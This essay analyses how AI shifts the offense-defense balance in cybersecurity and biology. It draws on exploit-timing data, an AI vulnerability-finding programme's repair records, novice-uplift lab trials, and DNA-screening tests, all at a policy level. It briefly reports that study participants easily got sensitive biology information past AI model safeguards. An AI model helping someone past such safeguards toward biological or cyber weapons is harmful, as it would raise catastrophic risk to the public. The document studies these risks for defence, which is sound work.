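Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives another reason to doubt that a defender should aim to outspend the attacker. An attacker who spends 1 unit against a defender's 2 still has 0.8 zero-days on average, while an attacker who spends 100 against a defender's 10 has none. The defender becomes safe by finding nearly every vulnerability, though outspending the attacker helps until then.

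Early access to new models could let defenders avoid the worst of the rise in zero-days. If the defender reaches 8 units while the attacker is still at 2, the attacker has 0.4 zero-days, compared with 2.5 when both are at 5. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model to makers of critical software before anyone else. The method works only while attackers lack an equally good model, which no company or government can guarantee in a world of many powers.

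### Surviving the climb

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have only one round, in which each side uses everything it has, so they cannot represent, for example, a second wave of missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would usually leave the overall pattern unchanged, though they have not studied this in depth. They may well be right about the pattern, but a defender has to survive the early rounds to benefit from the later ones.

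Suppose that each year brings new software with ten flaws, and that both sides raise their effort by one unit a year from 1 to 10. Over the ten years, the attacker can expect 16.5 zero-days, with none in the last year. If each zero-day has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster from which the defender cannot recover, the defender has about an 85 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the defender's chance falls to about 18 per cent, although the balance at the end of the decade is just as favourable. The defender does better if effort rises faster. If it rises by two units a year, the increase takes five years, the attacker can expect 8 zero-days, and at 10 per cent each the defender has about a 43 per cent chance.

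For most software the chance of an unrecoverable disaster is tiny, so companies can suffer losses for years and still reach the level of investment at which defence wins. The chance could be much higher for a weapon that can kill a large share of humanity. In that case, a prediction that defence will eventually win is not very reassuring, as Buterin seems to accept.

Knowing that the danger is temporary could increase it. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that a state with a short-lived advantage has a reason to attack before losing it. Van Evera described the same temptation in declining states, but here it would affect any state that expected its rivals' defences to catch up. Arms spending could also be high. If *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is right about the costly middle range, OD-scaling takes states through it twice, first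 as the balance moves toward attackers and then as it moves back.

How much the climb harms a divided world depends partly on what its members share. Suppose ten countries use the same program, which has ten flaws, and each country can search enough to find one flaw, as can an attacker. If each country repairs only its own copies and keeps its finding secret, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days against any one of them. If the countries share their findings but all search at random, they will together miss about 35 per cent of the flaws on average, and the attacker can expect to have 0.35 zero-days. If they also divide up the program to avoid repeating work, they will find all ten flaws and the attacker will have no zero-days.

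This doesn't require a single authority, because a software repair takes almost no effort to copy. Soldiers guarding one border, by contrast, cannot guard another at the same time. But even in software, rivals have a reason to withhold repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that governments reportedly stockpile zero-days for future attacks. A government that hides a flaw to use against its rivals also leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

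## Evidence from cyberattack and cyberdefence

Cybersecurity is the best place to test Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that growing investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders, because people attack computers every day and security companies count the attacks. Wars between great powers are so rare that Fearon had to compare whole centuries. Recent data on cyberattacks are especially useful because AI lets anyone put far more effort into searching software for flaws.

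### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the many policymakers who assume attackers have the advantage in cyberspace have neither a clear definition nor a measurement of that advantage. She compares each side's net benefit, which is what it gains from an operation minus what it spends.

She accepts that complicated software helps attackers, because a system with a vast number of flaws will always contain some that the defender has not fixed. But organisations can do a lot to reduce this advantage. Software makers can check for common errors before release, and administrators can keep scanning and updating their machines. Defenders also have full access to their own systems, which attackers lack. In her view, most failures of defence up to 2017 came from poor management, and attackers did well mainly because their goals were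 simpler.

Damaging machinery is a less simple goal for attackers. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, which she attributes to the United States and Israel. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Intelligence was the attackers' main expense. Engineers pass on much of their knowledge of a plant by word of mouth and never store it on a computer, so spies have to collect it in person.

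The cost ratio in this operation favoured defence, but the attackers went ahead because both sides thought the fate of Iran's programme was worth far more than either of them spent. A government that cares enough about its goal will attack even when attacking costs more than defending.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, because the Iranian plant was isolated and fairly cheap to secure, while the operation against it was enormous. Cost figures for attacks are also very uncertain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions estimates that differ by six orders of magnitude, a gap as wide as that between $1,000 and $1 billion. Stuxnet refutes the claim that attack is always cheaper in cyberspace, but it can't show which side usually pays more.

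Valeriano agrees with Slayton that skill matters, and thinks it deserves more study than the balance itself. If they are right, two countries that run the same software can face different balances because one has better administrators.

### No single effect of AI

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders, nine that it favours attackers, and 48 claims about cyber conflict in general, and asks how AI might change each of them. He expects 44 different effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

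In Lohn's list of advantages, defenders design the networks that attackers have to cross, can watch what happens on them and can recover from a breach. Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, and may need to succeed only once. AI can help defenders by watching a network all night, and attackers by trying thousands of targets. The effects also depend on who is involved. Lohn's attackers range from governments to bored teenagers with borrowed tools, and his defenders range from major banks to small firms that can't afford a security team. He calls his assessments preliminary.

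Withers (2025) is more worried in the CNAS report *Tipping the Scales*. He thinks that up to 2025 AI had on balance helped defenders, by letting them watch more systems and respond faster, but that this advantage might not last. One reason is that the most capable models are expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can afford to use them on one part.

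Suppose that a thorough search of one program costs $50,000 and a company relies on 2,000 programs. Searching them all would cost $100 million, which few companies could pay. But other companies use most of the same programs. If a thousand of them shared the bill, each would pay $100,000. Withers's argument is therefore stronger for software that one organisation built for itself than for software that everyone uses and someone else maintains.

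He also expects AI to remove a limit on attackers. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though many experts had predicted a decisive one. Sophisticated operations took months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so they were hard to time with the movements of an army. AI systems that could run a whole operation without people would make this timing much easier. Withers nevertheless says the outcome is not predetermined, and wants governments to fund AI research that helps defenders more than attackers.

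### Why defenders are slower to automate

His remaining worry is that AI makes mistakes, which hurt defenders more than attackers. A year later, Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made much the same argument in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He begins with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker has to work out, for instance, whether a flaw is usable or how to avoid detection.

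Martin (2026) reports Chismon's reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool either works or doesn't, and automated systems learn well from such clear results. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. It also takes place on live systems, where a faulty repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Someone has to weigh each action and answer for it. To a company's directors, a botched repair may look much like an attack, except that they can reprimand the defender who caused it.

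A defender can have more reason than an attacker to keep a person in charge of its AI, even when the defender's AI is far more reliable. Suppose an attacker's AI succeeds in one attempt out of ten. After twenty independent attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and the failures may have done the attacker little harm. Suppose a defender's AI installs repairs correctly 99 times out of 100. After a hundred repairs, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has broken something.

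Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judge other uses partly by how predictable and reversible their effects are. But he regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a unit of effort as equally easy for attackers and defenders to apply, but by Chismon's account it is currently harder for defenders.

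### A hundred thousand flaws

On 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published that year under the standard international numbering system. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report, compares this with 48,150 in all of 2025 and quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the new reports to searches with AI. VulnCheck estimates that the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

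If the estimate of 1.4 per cent holds for both years, the number of published flaws that attackers use has about doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. This is roughly what the model predicts for its early stage.

There are good reasons not to rely on that calculation. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. Published flaws have multiplied partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue the official identification numbers, a change unrelated to how much software is at risk. The number of exploited flaws also differs from the number of attacks. Martin noted in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months earlier, Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited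 in the Wild*, had reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

A more basic problem with using public counts to test the model is that they omit a zero-day until a defender learns of it. The counts show that defenders are finding many more flaws, but not how many they have missed or how many of those attackers already know about. The model's curve peaks when each side has found half the flaws, and nobody knows the total, so the counts cannot show whether that point has been reached.

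### Found but not repaired

The data are more informative about repairs. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave makers of critical software early access to its Mythos model. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may read and use, for vulnerabilities and publishes a record of what happens to its reports. The table combines figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

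| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the AI found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In about two months, the AI found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws and Anthropic forwarded about 3,000 more reports, but only 15 more repairs were recorded in the ledger. VulnCheck concludes that the project is overwhelming the maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, often as volunteers. It adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner.

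The gap between flaws found and flaws repaired is smaller than VulnCheck's comparison of 37,966 findings with 217 repairs suggests. Most of those findings are candidates that only Anthropic has checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The ledger also omits unannounced repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed repairs to 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That count had risen from 217 within a month, which suggests that some of the earlier shortfall was due to slow record-keeping.

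Even so, 629 out of 5,087 is only about 12 per cent. In the zero-day model with ten flaws, if defenders repair 12 per cent of what they find, the attacker has about 4.7 usable flaws when both sides put in five units of effort and about 8.8 when both put in ten, and the model never reaches the later stage where defenders win. Many of the reports are recent, so the true repair rate must be higher than 12 per cent. Measuring how much higher would require following each report for a year or so.

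Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Most of these may have been small, so the number isn't directly comparable with the open-source figures. But it fits Slayton's emphasis on organisation. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can assign someone to repair it the same day, whereas a volunteer who receives a hundred reports from a stranger has to check each one first.

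### The race after publication

Attackers move quickly once a software flaw is public. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 exploited flaws between late 2024 and mid-2026, using reports from servers that run the company's security software. Attackers tried 36 per cent of these flaws within a day of publication, another 27 per cent within a week and another 22 per cent within a month. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that in November 2026 attackers began using five flaws in a health-records program within 24 hours after the flaws received their official numbers.

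Lohn and Jackson estimated that half of the affected machines get a repair within about 100 days. If that is still roughly right, attackers have tried 85 per cent of the attacked flaws CrowdSec tracked long before half of the machines are safe. CrowdSec sells security and its sample excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so an ordinary flaw is much less urgent than these figures suggest, but a hospital can't tell in advance which flaws are ordinary.

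People who find a software flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before they make it public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, in response to the use of AI to find flaws. The 30-day period is due to start in January 2027.

The case for a short disclosure deadline depends on how soon an attacker is likely to find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any month, the risk of discovery is 27 per cent over three months and 10 per cent over one. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 per cent, the risks become 66 and 30 per cent. A shorter deadline therefore prevents more harm as attackers' tools improve, provided that the maker repairs the flaw in time. If the maker doesn't, publication reveals an unrepaired flaw to every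 attacker.

### Do different tools find the same flaws?

Markovic's figures suggested that AI security tools seldom find the same flaws, which would be bad for defenders. Anthropic's ledger provides weak evidence of more overlap. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,654 in two months. If all of these are among the 7,349 entries Anthropic has published, they make up about 23 per cent of the total.

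Some duplicates may be flaws that another person or tool had already reported, which is the kind of overlap that helps defenders. Others may be flaws that Anthropic's own AI reported twice, which wouldn't show what attackers can find. The jump may also come from someone sorting an old backlog. A proper test would run several tools on the same programs with the same budget, and have people confirm each finding before comparing the lists. The most important comparison would be between the tools that defenders use and those that attackers can get.

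Defenders can avoid part of this race through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. A valid proof rules out every flaw of that kind, including those no tool would have found. Such proofs used to take specialists years even for small programs, but AI is reducing the work they take. They come closer than any search to the complete coverage the model requires, though only for the properties someone thought to state. Saxe's objection still applies, since no statement captures everything people want from a program.

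### Who gets the best tools first

Early access to better tools could let defenders avoid the worst part of the curve, but someone has to decide which defenders get it. The security company LRQA reports in *The Defenders Window* that Glasswing included roughly 50 firms and that another scheme was open to thousands of approved defenders. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic replaced its separate programmes with three levels of access.

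A firm outside these schemes still benefits when a participant repairs a program the firm uses, provided it installs the repair promptly. It gets no help with software it wrote itself. The NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned in May 2025 of a growing gap between organisations that could keep up with AI-assisted attackers and those that could not. The same gap could open between countries, because a private company in one country now decides who elsewhere gets early access to the most capable tools.

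Governments have reason to dislike that dependence. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a planned sovereign system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. If every country does the same, they will search much of the same software many times over, though they would waste little effort if they shared what they found. A repair to an open-source program protects its users in Beijing as well as in London, and Anthropic has already contributed in this way by reporting flaws to 680 such projects. Governments could share their findings without a world authority, but they would have to disclose flaws that they might have used against one another.

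Slayton argues that they would lose little by doing so. Attack and defence require nearly the same skills, since one of the best ways to protect a system is to try to break into it. A state can therefore keep its hackers in practice on its own networks, and publish the flaws they find instead of storing them. She adds that trying to attack rivals makes them more suspicious. Even a defensive search for information inside a foreign network looks like preparation for an attack, because the difference lies in the intention. This is Jervis's security dilemma, in a case where offensive and defensive tools look almost alike.

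Her argument persuades only a government that wants general readiness. A government that wants access to a particular rival's systems in a crisis will want to keep the flaws that provide it. Secrecy makes it hard to know how many governments have kept such flaws.

### Damage that people can repair

States already attack one another's computers all the time. In the year to May 2026 the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's essential services and the organisations that support them. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC believed about three quarters of these had links to states. None of this has led to a war between Britain and the countries it suspects. Lohn mentions an idea from Healey and Jervis that cyberattacks may act as a "pressure release valve", giving rivals a way to hurt each other without fighting. If attackers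 do have the advantage in cyberspace, that advantage has made a divided world less secure and more quarrelsome there without forcing it to unite.

But states may be able to tolerate these attacks mainly because the damage has been limited. Withers cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which first hit Ukrainian businesses and then spread around the world, causing over $10 billion of damage. That was about 1/8,000 of world output that year, while Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a loss of more than half. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity, but engineers restored it within hours.

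Future attacks on physical systems could be worse. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Stuxnet suggests that lasting physical damage is difficult and expensive to cause. But Slayton found that skilled labour accounted for most of the cost on both sides, and AI is making much of that labour cheaper. AI would help less with knowledge that a plant's engineers have never written down.

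Lohn points out that a cyberattack could in principle cause disasters in almost any other field, so cyberspace is not safe in itself. But most of the evidence comes from attacks whose victims recovered. A company that loses its records can restore them from a backup, repair the flaw and spend more on security the following year, whereas deaths in an epidemic are irreversible.

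## Evidence from biology

Most writers on the subject call biology offense-dominant, mainly because an attacker only has to release a contagious disease, and infected people then spread it without meaning to. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that cures for engineered diseases would take a long time to develop, and that many viruses still have no cure. According to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), defenders also need to understand biology more deeply than attackers do, because living things are hard to repair.

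If these arguments are right, biology is more dangerous to a divided world than software is, because an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others before anyone has a vaccine.

### From sequence to vaccine

Scientists developed the Covid-19 vaccines faster than any before them, but it still took almost two years to reach half of the world's people.

| Step | Date | Days since the sequence |
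|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives it in a trial | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| The United States authorises its first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech | 11 December 2020 | 335 |
| About half of the world's people have had at least one dose of some vaccine | Early November 2021 | About 660 |

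An article in the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks (2026) divides biological defence into detecting an attack, developing a countermeasure and getting it to people. It argues that mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, have decisively improved the second step. Scientists can design such a vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genome. But design was already the quick part of producing Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, and nearly all of the time went on trials, manufacturing and delivery.

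Some of the delay was avoidable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. Shorter notice would have saved only weeks, because the trial would still have had to run until enough volunteers had been exposed to the disease.

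The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even that might be too slow without other defences. If infections doubled every four days, one case would become more than 33 million in 100 days. If other defences slowed the doubling to every eight days, the total would be about 5,800.

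### Five comparisons

Bengio and colleagues say that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. They cite *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. According to Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), that paper makes five broad comparisons between attackers and defenders, four of which favour attackers.

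Attackers have the advantage of speed, since pathogens multiply faster than people can make and distribute vaccines. Attack is also cheaper. Turner puts the cost of making a pathogen at perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and emergency staff cost billions and require continual spending. An attacker can choose one disease, while defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and any number of engineered ones. The defender's dilemma applies too, since a single failure might be catastrophic. Defenders' only advantages are more money, better equipment and the ability to work openly.

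This is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement. Four of the five comparisons favour attackers, but that count does not show which side is ahead overall. The one that favours defenders may matter more than the other four together, because a lack of skill and the need for secrecy can stop an attack before it starts. The comparisons of cost and of the number of threats also assume that defenders need a separate defence against each disease. Clean air is an exception because it protects against many airborne diseases at once, and it also prevents colds and influenza even when there is no attack.

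The record so far gives some support to the view that technology favours defenders. The price of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, and many other biological techniques have improved, without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. But difficulty reading genomes was never what stopped people from making biological weapons. If a lack of practical skill is what stops them, the record is reassuring only as long as that skill stays rare.

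### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could make the ability to release a plague common. He starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's observation that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Amodei thinks the two seldom go together, because a person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a great deal to lose.

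There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs to his victims, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks even they lacked the ability to do so.

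Amodei fears that an AI system could guide someone of average ability through making a biological weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support staff guide a customer through a repair. People who want to kill would then have the same ability as people who almost never want to. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company responded by adding filters that block answers about biological weapons. In some models, these filters account for close to 5 per cent of running costs, and Amodei worries that competitors will leave them out to save money.

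The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few violent people may want to use disease, because they might infect themselves, could not easily choose their victims, and would need months of patience. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible. But he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years, and he points out that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been very patient.

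### Trials with beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that companies normally add to the models. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of building a virus.

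Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit and the doubling that Anthropic reported, but not the tripling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

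The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI models have also improved a great deal since then. But the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret.

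Novices gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

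AI therefore seems to have provided knowledge much better than it provided practical laboratory skill. That gap protects people only while laboratory work has to be done by hand, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment. They also say it is still disputed whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes existing experts more dangerous, and a trial with beginners cannot settle that question.

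Trials also don't measure how many people will attempt an attack. Suppose ten groups a year try, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 10 per cent. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 13 per cent. If AI instead left each group's chance unchanged but raised the number of groups trying to a hundred, by convincing more of them that an attack was feasible, it would rise to about 63 per cent.

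### Defences against an unknown disease

Amodei expects little from defence, because detection, vaccination and treatment all require organising huge numbers of people very quickly. Several defences avoid this problem because they work before anyone has identified the disease.

Filters remove airborne particles whatever they carry. Far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, inactivate microbes in occupied rooms. British researchers found that the lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by more than 90 per cent in a room-sized test chamber, but ordinary buildings are harder to light evenly and few have the lamps. An N95 respirator, the standard American type, filters out at least 95 per cent of particles in a laboratory test, but protects less if it fits badly.

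Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. People can use the results to decide when to put on their respirators, but the sequencing itself doesn't prevent infections.

These defences can stop an outbreak without being perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air and respirators each halved that number, and their effects multiplied, each infected person would infect 0.75 others on average and the outbreak would die out. With only one measure, the average would be 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing.

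If a reusable respirator costs $30, buying one for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $240 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of a year's world output. That is a large sum for a threat that may never come, but far less than the trillions that the Covid pandemic cost. Cleaning the air in every home, bus and workplace would cost far more than respirators, since the equipment needs electricity and replacement parts.

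OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists clean air, respirators and metagenomic sequencing among the defences that AI might improve, but does not give their costs or estimate how well they work. OpenAI had launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme a month earlier, in May 2026. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the programme pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and OpenAI is also giving access to selected American and allied government bodies. The programme's first partners include CEPI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (which is working on medical countermeasures) and a company that screens DNA orders.

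This fits Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration, and OpenAI uses the phrase itself. The announcement describes what the partners intend to do, so it is not yet evidence that the balance between attack and defence has shifted. Most of the projects it describes would speed up research and analysis, but during Covid the longest delays came after the vaccine was designed. An AI model that sped up trials or manufacturing would help more than one that cut design time from two days to two hours.

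### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that checks both the sequence and the customer can refuse a dangerous order, which is much cheaper than fighting an epidemic. At the beginning of 2026, however, no federal law in the United States required suppliers to check. Amodei cites a test by researchers at MIT in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

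The result shows that most suppliers lacked a safeguard that many people assume exists. It does not show that 36 companies would have armed a terrorist, because turning the DNA into a virus would take much more work. Better screening software may also be necessary, because AI can design sequences that match nothing on a list of known dangers. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, the screening company in OpenAI's programme, therefore tries to predict what a sequence would do.

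Amodei supports compulsory screening but sees it as a complement to safeguards on AI models. Those safeguards have gaps too. Bengio and colleagues cite one survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards. They cite another in which 23 per cent of the most capable tools had high potential for misuse, and more than three fifths of those were fully open source.

### Can defenders cover every route?

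If biology meets Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions for OD-scaling, heavy investment by both sides should eventually favour defenders. This is an inference from their work, since they did not apply the conditions to disease.

One condition is that a defender who fully covers an opening makes an attack there almost useless. Full coverage seems impossible if each possible disease counts as an opening, but much more feasible if each route of infection does, because thousands of diseases share a few routes, mainly air, water, food, touch and animals. Rich countries already cover water well, and treating drinking water has ended large cholera epidemics there. Protection against airborne infection could also be good enough without being complete, because an outbreak dies out once each case causes, on average, fewer than one other.

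Another condition is that defenders can cover every route at once, which is much less certain. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, researchers at RAND consider three catastrophic scenarios. In the first, a lethal disease spreads very fast between people. Respirators could work well here if people already had them. In the second, a disease infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. People would not know to put on their respirators, so safety would depend on air cleaning that runs all the time, or on sequencing that detects the outbreak. In the third, a pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment. Protecting people indoors would not be enough, because they would also have to grow food and go outside.

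Biology meets the remaining conditions, which concern the danger at lower levels of investment. An attacker can use a route that defenders have neglected, and may need only one outbreak to take hold.

For diseases that spread mainly between people through the air, the balance therefore probably shifts towards defenders, at a price rich countries could pay. Nobody has shown that it shifts at any affordable price for a pathogen that persists in the environment. As of 2026, the world has bought very little of this protection, so AI and biotechnology are improving at a stage when, according to the model, improvements should help attackers.

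### Governments and blowback

A government that released a contagious disease could not keep it out of its own country or those of its allies and trading partners. It would also risk retaliation if others traced the attack back to it. These dangers give governments a strong reason not to use such weapons, even if they are cheap to use and expensive to defend against.

Fear that a disease would spread back to their own people has not always stopped governments from building biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly ran an enormous programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors who might have found it. Even so, neither superpower released a contagious disease against the other.

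New technology could weaken that restraint. Amodei fears that advances in biology will eventually allow more selective attacks, which would be less likely to harm the attacker's own people. Strong defences could also weaken it, as in the sealed border example in *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*. A country with clean air in every building could reduce this danger by helping its rivals install it too, which would also make its intentions easier to trust.

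Governments may also find it hard to tell an attack from a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes how someone could fake digital evidence of an attack when no virus exists. A government could use this evidence to justify sanctions or war. International teams with the right to investigate outbreaks would help with both problems, and countries can create them without giving up their independence.

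### The weakest link

The risk of blowback or retaliation might not deter a lone attacker or a small cult. Defending against them means either preventing them from making a weapon or protecting everyone from its effects. A divided world is bad at preventing people from making weapons, but better at protecting against the effects.

Prevention is only as effective as its least careful participant. If 37 of the 38 suppliers in the MIT test had refused the order, a determined customer could still have gone to the last one. Countries have the same problem with screening as with policing, since suppliers in one lax country could post DNA anywhere. Information is even harder to control, since one laboratory can publish a dangerous dataset for the whole world. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal for tiered access, which would reserve the most easily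 misused data for legitimate scientists. That would work only if every institution holding the data took part, and it might slow research on cures.

A country can keep itself fairly safe from some diseases without controlling its neighbours. Suppose clean air and respirators have reduced the average number of people each case infects there to 0.75. An infected traveller who arrives will then lead to about four cases on average, including the traveller, however badly the disease is spreading abroad. The country could not keep itself safe in this way from a pathogen that persists in the environment, and prevention would again be the main hope.

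Its neighbours might still suffer terribly. When about half of the world's people had received a Covid vaccine, fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries had. A divided world that left each government to buy its own protection would probably repeat that pattern, and deaths among billions of unprotected people would be a catastrophe even if the richest countries escaped. Rich governments could pay for poorer countries' defences, as they already do for some vaccines, but no authority can make them do so.

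A treaty on DNA screening would require less of governments. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships do not want a massive bioterrorist attack. Governments that joined could refuse to trade in laboratory equipment with any country whose DNA suppliers did not screen orders. That would put heavy pressure on a small country, but much less on a great power that made its own equipment.

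## AI, nuclear deterrence and the great powers

Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample to the claim that a divided world is safe only where defence is easy. No government can reliably protect its cities from them, yet the great powers have not fought one another on a large scale since the Korean War. Luck may explain part of this, but each power also knows that it could lose its own cities if it attacked another. AI might weaken this deterrent if it helped one side find the other's missiles or shoot them down.

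### Safety without defence

Fearon discusses nuclear deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's people without first defeating its army. A weak country can therefore do terrible damage to a strong one even while losing the war. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7 per cent of America's population and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a great power's protection to survive a determined attack by another great power. Now its own nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has been unable to make it give them up despite having thousands more warheads.

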